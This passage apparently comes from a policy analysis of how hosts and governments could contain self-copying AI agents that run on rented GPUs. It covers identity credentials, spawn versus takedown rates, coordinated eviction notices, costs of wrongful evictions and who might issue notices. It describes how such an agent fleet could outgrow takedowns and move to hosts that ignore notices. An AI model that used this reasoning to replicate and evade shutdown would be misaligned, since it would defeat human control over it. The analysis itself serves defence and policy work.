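Ball considers assigning identifiers either to individual agents or to the model they run on. In the second case, crimes by some copies could bar all self-sovereign copies of that model. He thinks this collective punishment would give the AI agents doing AI research a reason to align future models well. Hosts would find a model-wide ban imprecise, since agents and ordinary customers often run the same downloadable model.

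No widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which solved the equivalent problem for secure websites and became almost universal by issuing certificates free and automatically. Commercial platforms can vouch for their own agents but have no incentive to vouch for anyone else's, and an agent that runs its own software has no platform to vouch for it. Identities also multiply easily. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 humans behind them.

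Revoking credentials is also difficult. Current systems mostly rely on credentials that expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues say work poorly for long-running agents. They could work better for hosts, who could ask for a new credential at each lease renewal. But if agents can pass as people, an identifier for agents works only if people have one too. Ball accepts this, and doubts that Americans would trust a federal version.

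### Why one eviction achieves little

Qu and colleagues describe the survival of a self-copying agent as a race. Its line persists when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

meaning that it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. Their paper gives no measured value for either rate, so the figures below are illustrations.

Suppose an agent has 100 copies on 100 hosts, and each copy pays for a new one every 20 days on average, so the fleet starts about five copies a day. If one host evicts its copy, the others replace it in about five hours. The host gives up $99, or $7,920 in a slack market, to shrink the fleet by 1% for those five hours, and a rival host may well collect the rent instead.

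Eviction achieves far less when an agent has copies on other machines or can rent another machine before it loses its only copy. This weakens conscience as a motive for any host that cares mainly about results, such as one hoping to protect strangers. A host that simply wants no part in keeping the agent running still has reason to evict it.

Early evictions matter more for another reason. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a line with n copies eventually dies out with probability

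$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^{n}$$

as long as it spawns faster than it loses copies. If copies start twice as fast as hosts remove them, a line with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, whereas a line with ten has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

Coordinated notices make each host's eviction count for more. If all 100 hosts received a notice on the same day and 90 complied, ten copies would remain, and the fleet would need about 46 days to recover. To shrink the fleet over time, each round of notices has to remove a share of the copies greater than

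$$1 - e^{-\lambda_{\text{spawn}}t}$$

where t is the number of days between rounds. With the same growth rate, monthly rounds would have to remove 78% of the copies and weekly rounds only 30%. Frequent notices can therefore make up for a good deal of non-compliance.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a different set of hosts ignores each round of notices. In practice, the surviving copies would mostly be on machines whose owners had already ignored one notice, and an agent that learned from its losses would rent from those hosts again. The fleet could then grow until it filled their machines, much as Hjalmar Wijk expected. Notices might limit the fleet's size without eliminating it. Qu and colleagues similarly think that central control in general affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist.

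Slowing the growth of the fleet would also help. Qu and colleagues suggest creating economic obstacles for fully automated customers. If an agent can start a new copy only after saving 30 days' rent, requiring 60 days' rent up front would roughly halve its growth rate, and monthly notices would then need to remove only 53% of the copies. Honest customers would have to pay the extra rent up front too.

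### Who pays for mistakes

Kraakman also counted losses to innocent third parties among the costs of gatekeeping, and a host has little reason to consider them. If a data centre evicted everyone its half-hour check flagged, it would remove about 20 innocent customers for each agent it caught. Renters pay about $16,400 for thirty days on eight H100s, including Vast.ai's markup. If each evicted customer had to pay 10% more elsewhere, they would each lose about $1,600, or about $32,000 in total for every agent caught.

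Huang describes how some banks left Caribbean countries rather than risk punishment for serving money launderers, a practice known as de-risking. It hurts people who already have trouble getting a bank account. Hosts could cause similar harm. Token-paid marketplaces probably attract some customers who have no suitable bank card or can't pass a large cloud company's checks, and a nervous host would turn them away first.

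Huang argues that when gatekeepers compete, each gains by being visibly a little stricter than the others, because wrongdoers then go elsewhere. The others respond in kind, and all end up checking more than is useful to society. A GPU host could appear stricter by advertising that it scans for AI agents, but this would reduce its customers' privacy and might only send the agents to other hosts.

Rivals could also abuse the system by filing false reports. If ten hosts had a spare server and one host's tenant lost its lease, each of the others would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of winning the next order. Over thirty days, that chance is worth about $1,200 to a data centre like the one in the example. Anonymous reports should therefore require a deposit well above that sum, which the sender would lose if the report was false. The number of reports shouldn't count as evidence, because one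 person or agent can send them from many identities.

Some hosts would respond by moving to a network with looser rules, though notices alone give them little reason to. If one lease in 1,000 drew a notice, the average cost to the data centre in a slack market would be about $8 a lease. Customer identification could cost more. If it drove away enough renters to cut occupancy from 80% to 75%, the data centre would lose about $600 of margin a month. The stricter marketplace would also lose hosts that had nothing to do with AI agents.

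### Who would send the notice

No government appears to have published a plan for dealing with an ownerless agent on rented hardware. Several existing bodies could do part of the job:

- Police cybercrime units can approach a host about fraud or hacking, but an agent that has committed no crime gives them little to investigate.
- Sanctions offices already publish wallet addresses that hosts can screen, though they normally need a target that somebody owns or controls.
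- A marketplace company such as Vast.ai can see all the leases on its own service and could remove a tenant everywhere on it at once. Akash has no equivalent.
- Computer emergency response teams, which coordinate the response to cyberattacks, are used to warning many organisations at once, but usually can't order a private business to drop a customer.

Reid and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. They point out that parts of a joint response already exist elsewhere. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and software registries withdraw faulty releases. But a response to runaway agents would have to work across platforms with no common operator, and the operators lack a forum for coordinating and legal protection for acting together. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together. It is also unclear who would be liable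 for the interruption if an operator triggered a halt by mistake.

A government that wanted hosts to evict AI tenants could pay them instead of fining them. Compensating 100 data centres for evicting one tenant each would cost about $9,900 in a tight market and $792,000 in a slack one, and compensating 100 hobbyists would cost at most $9,600. Even the largest sum is modest for a national agency, although the total would grow quickly if the evictions were repeated every week. The payments should not exceed the cost of the idle time, since hosts that profited from evictions would have a reason to welcome suspicious tenants. The agency would also need a budget for compensating customers it had mistaken for agents, though some would not claim the money because they would have to give their names.
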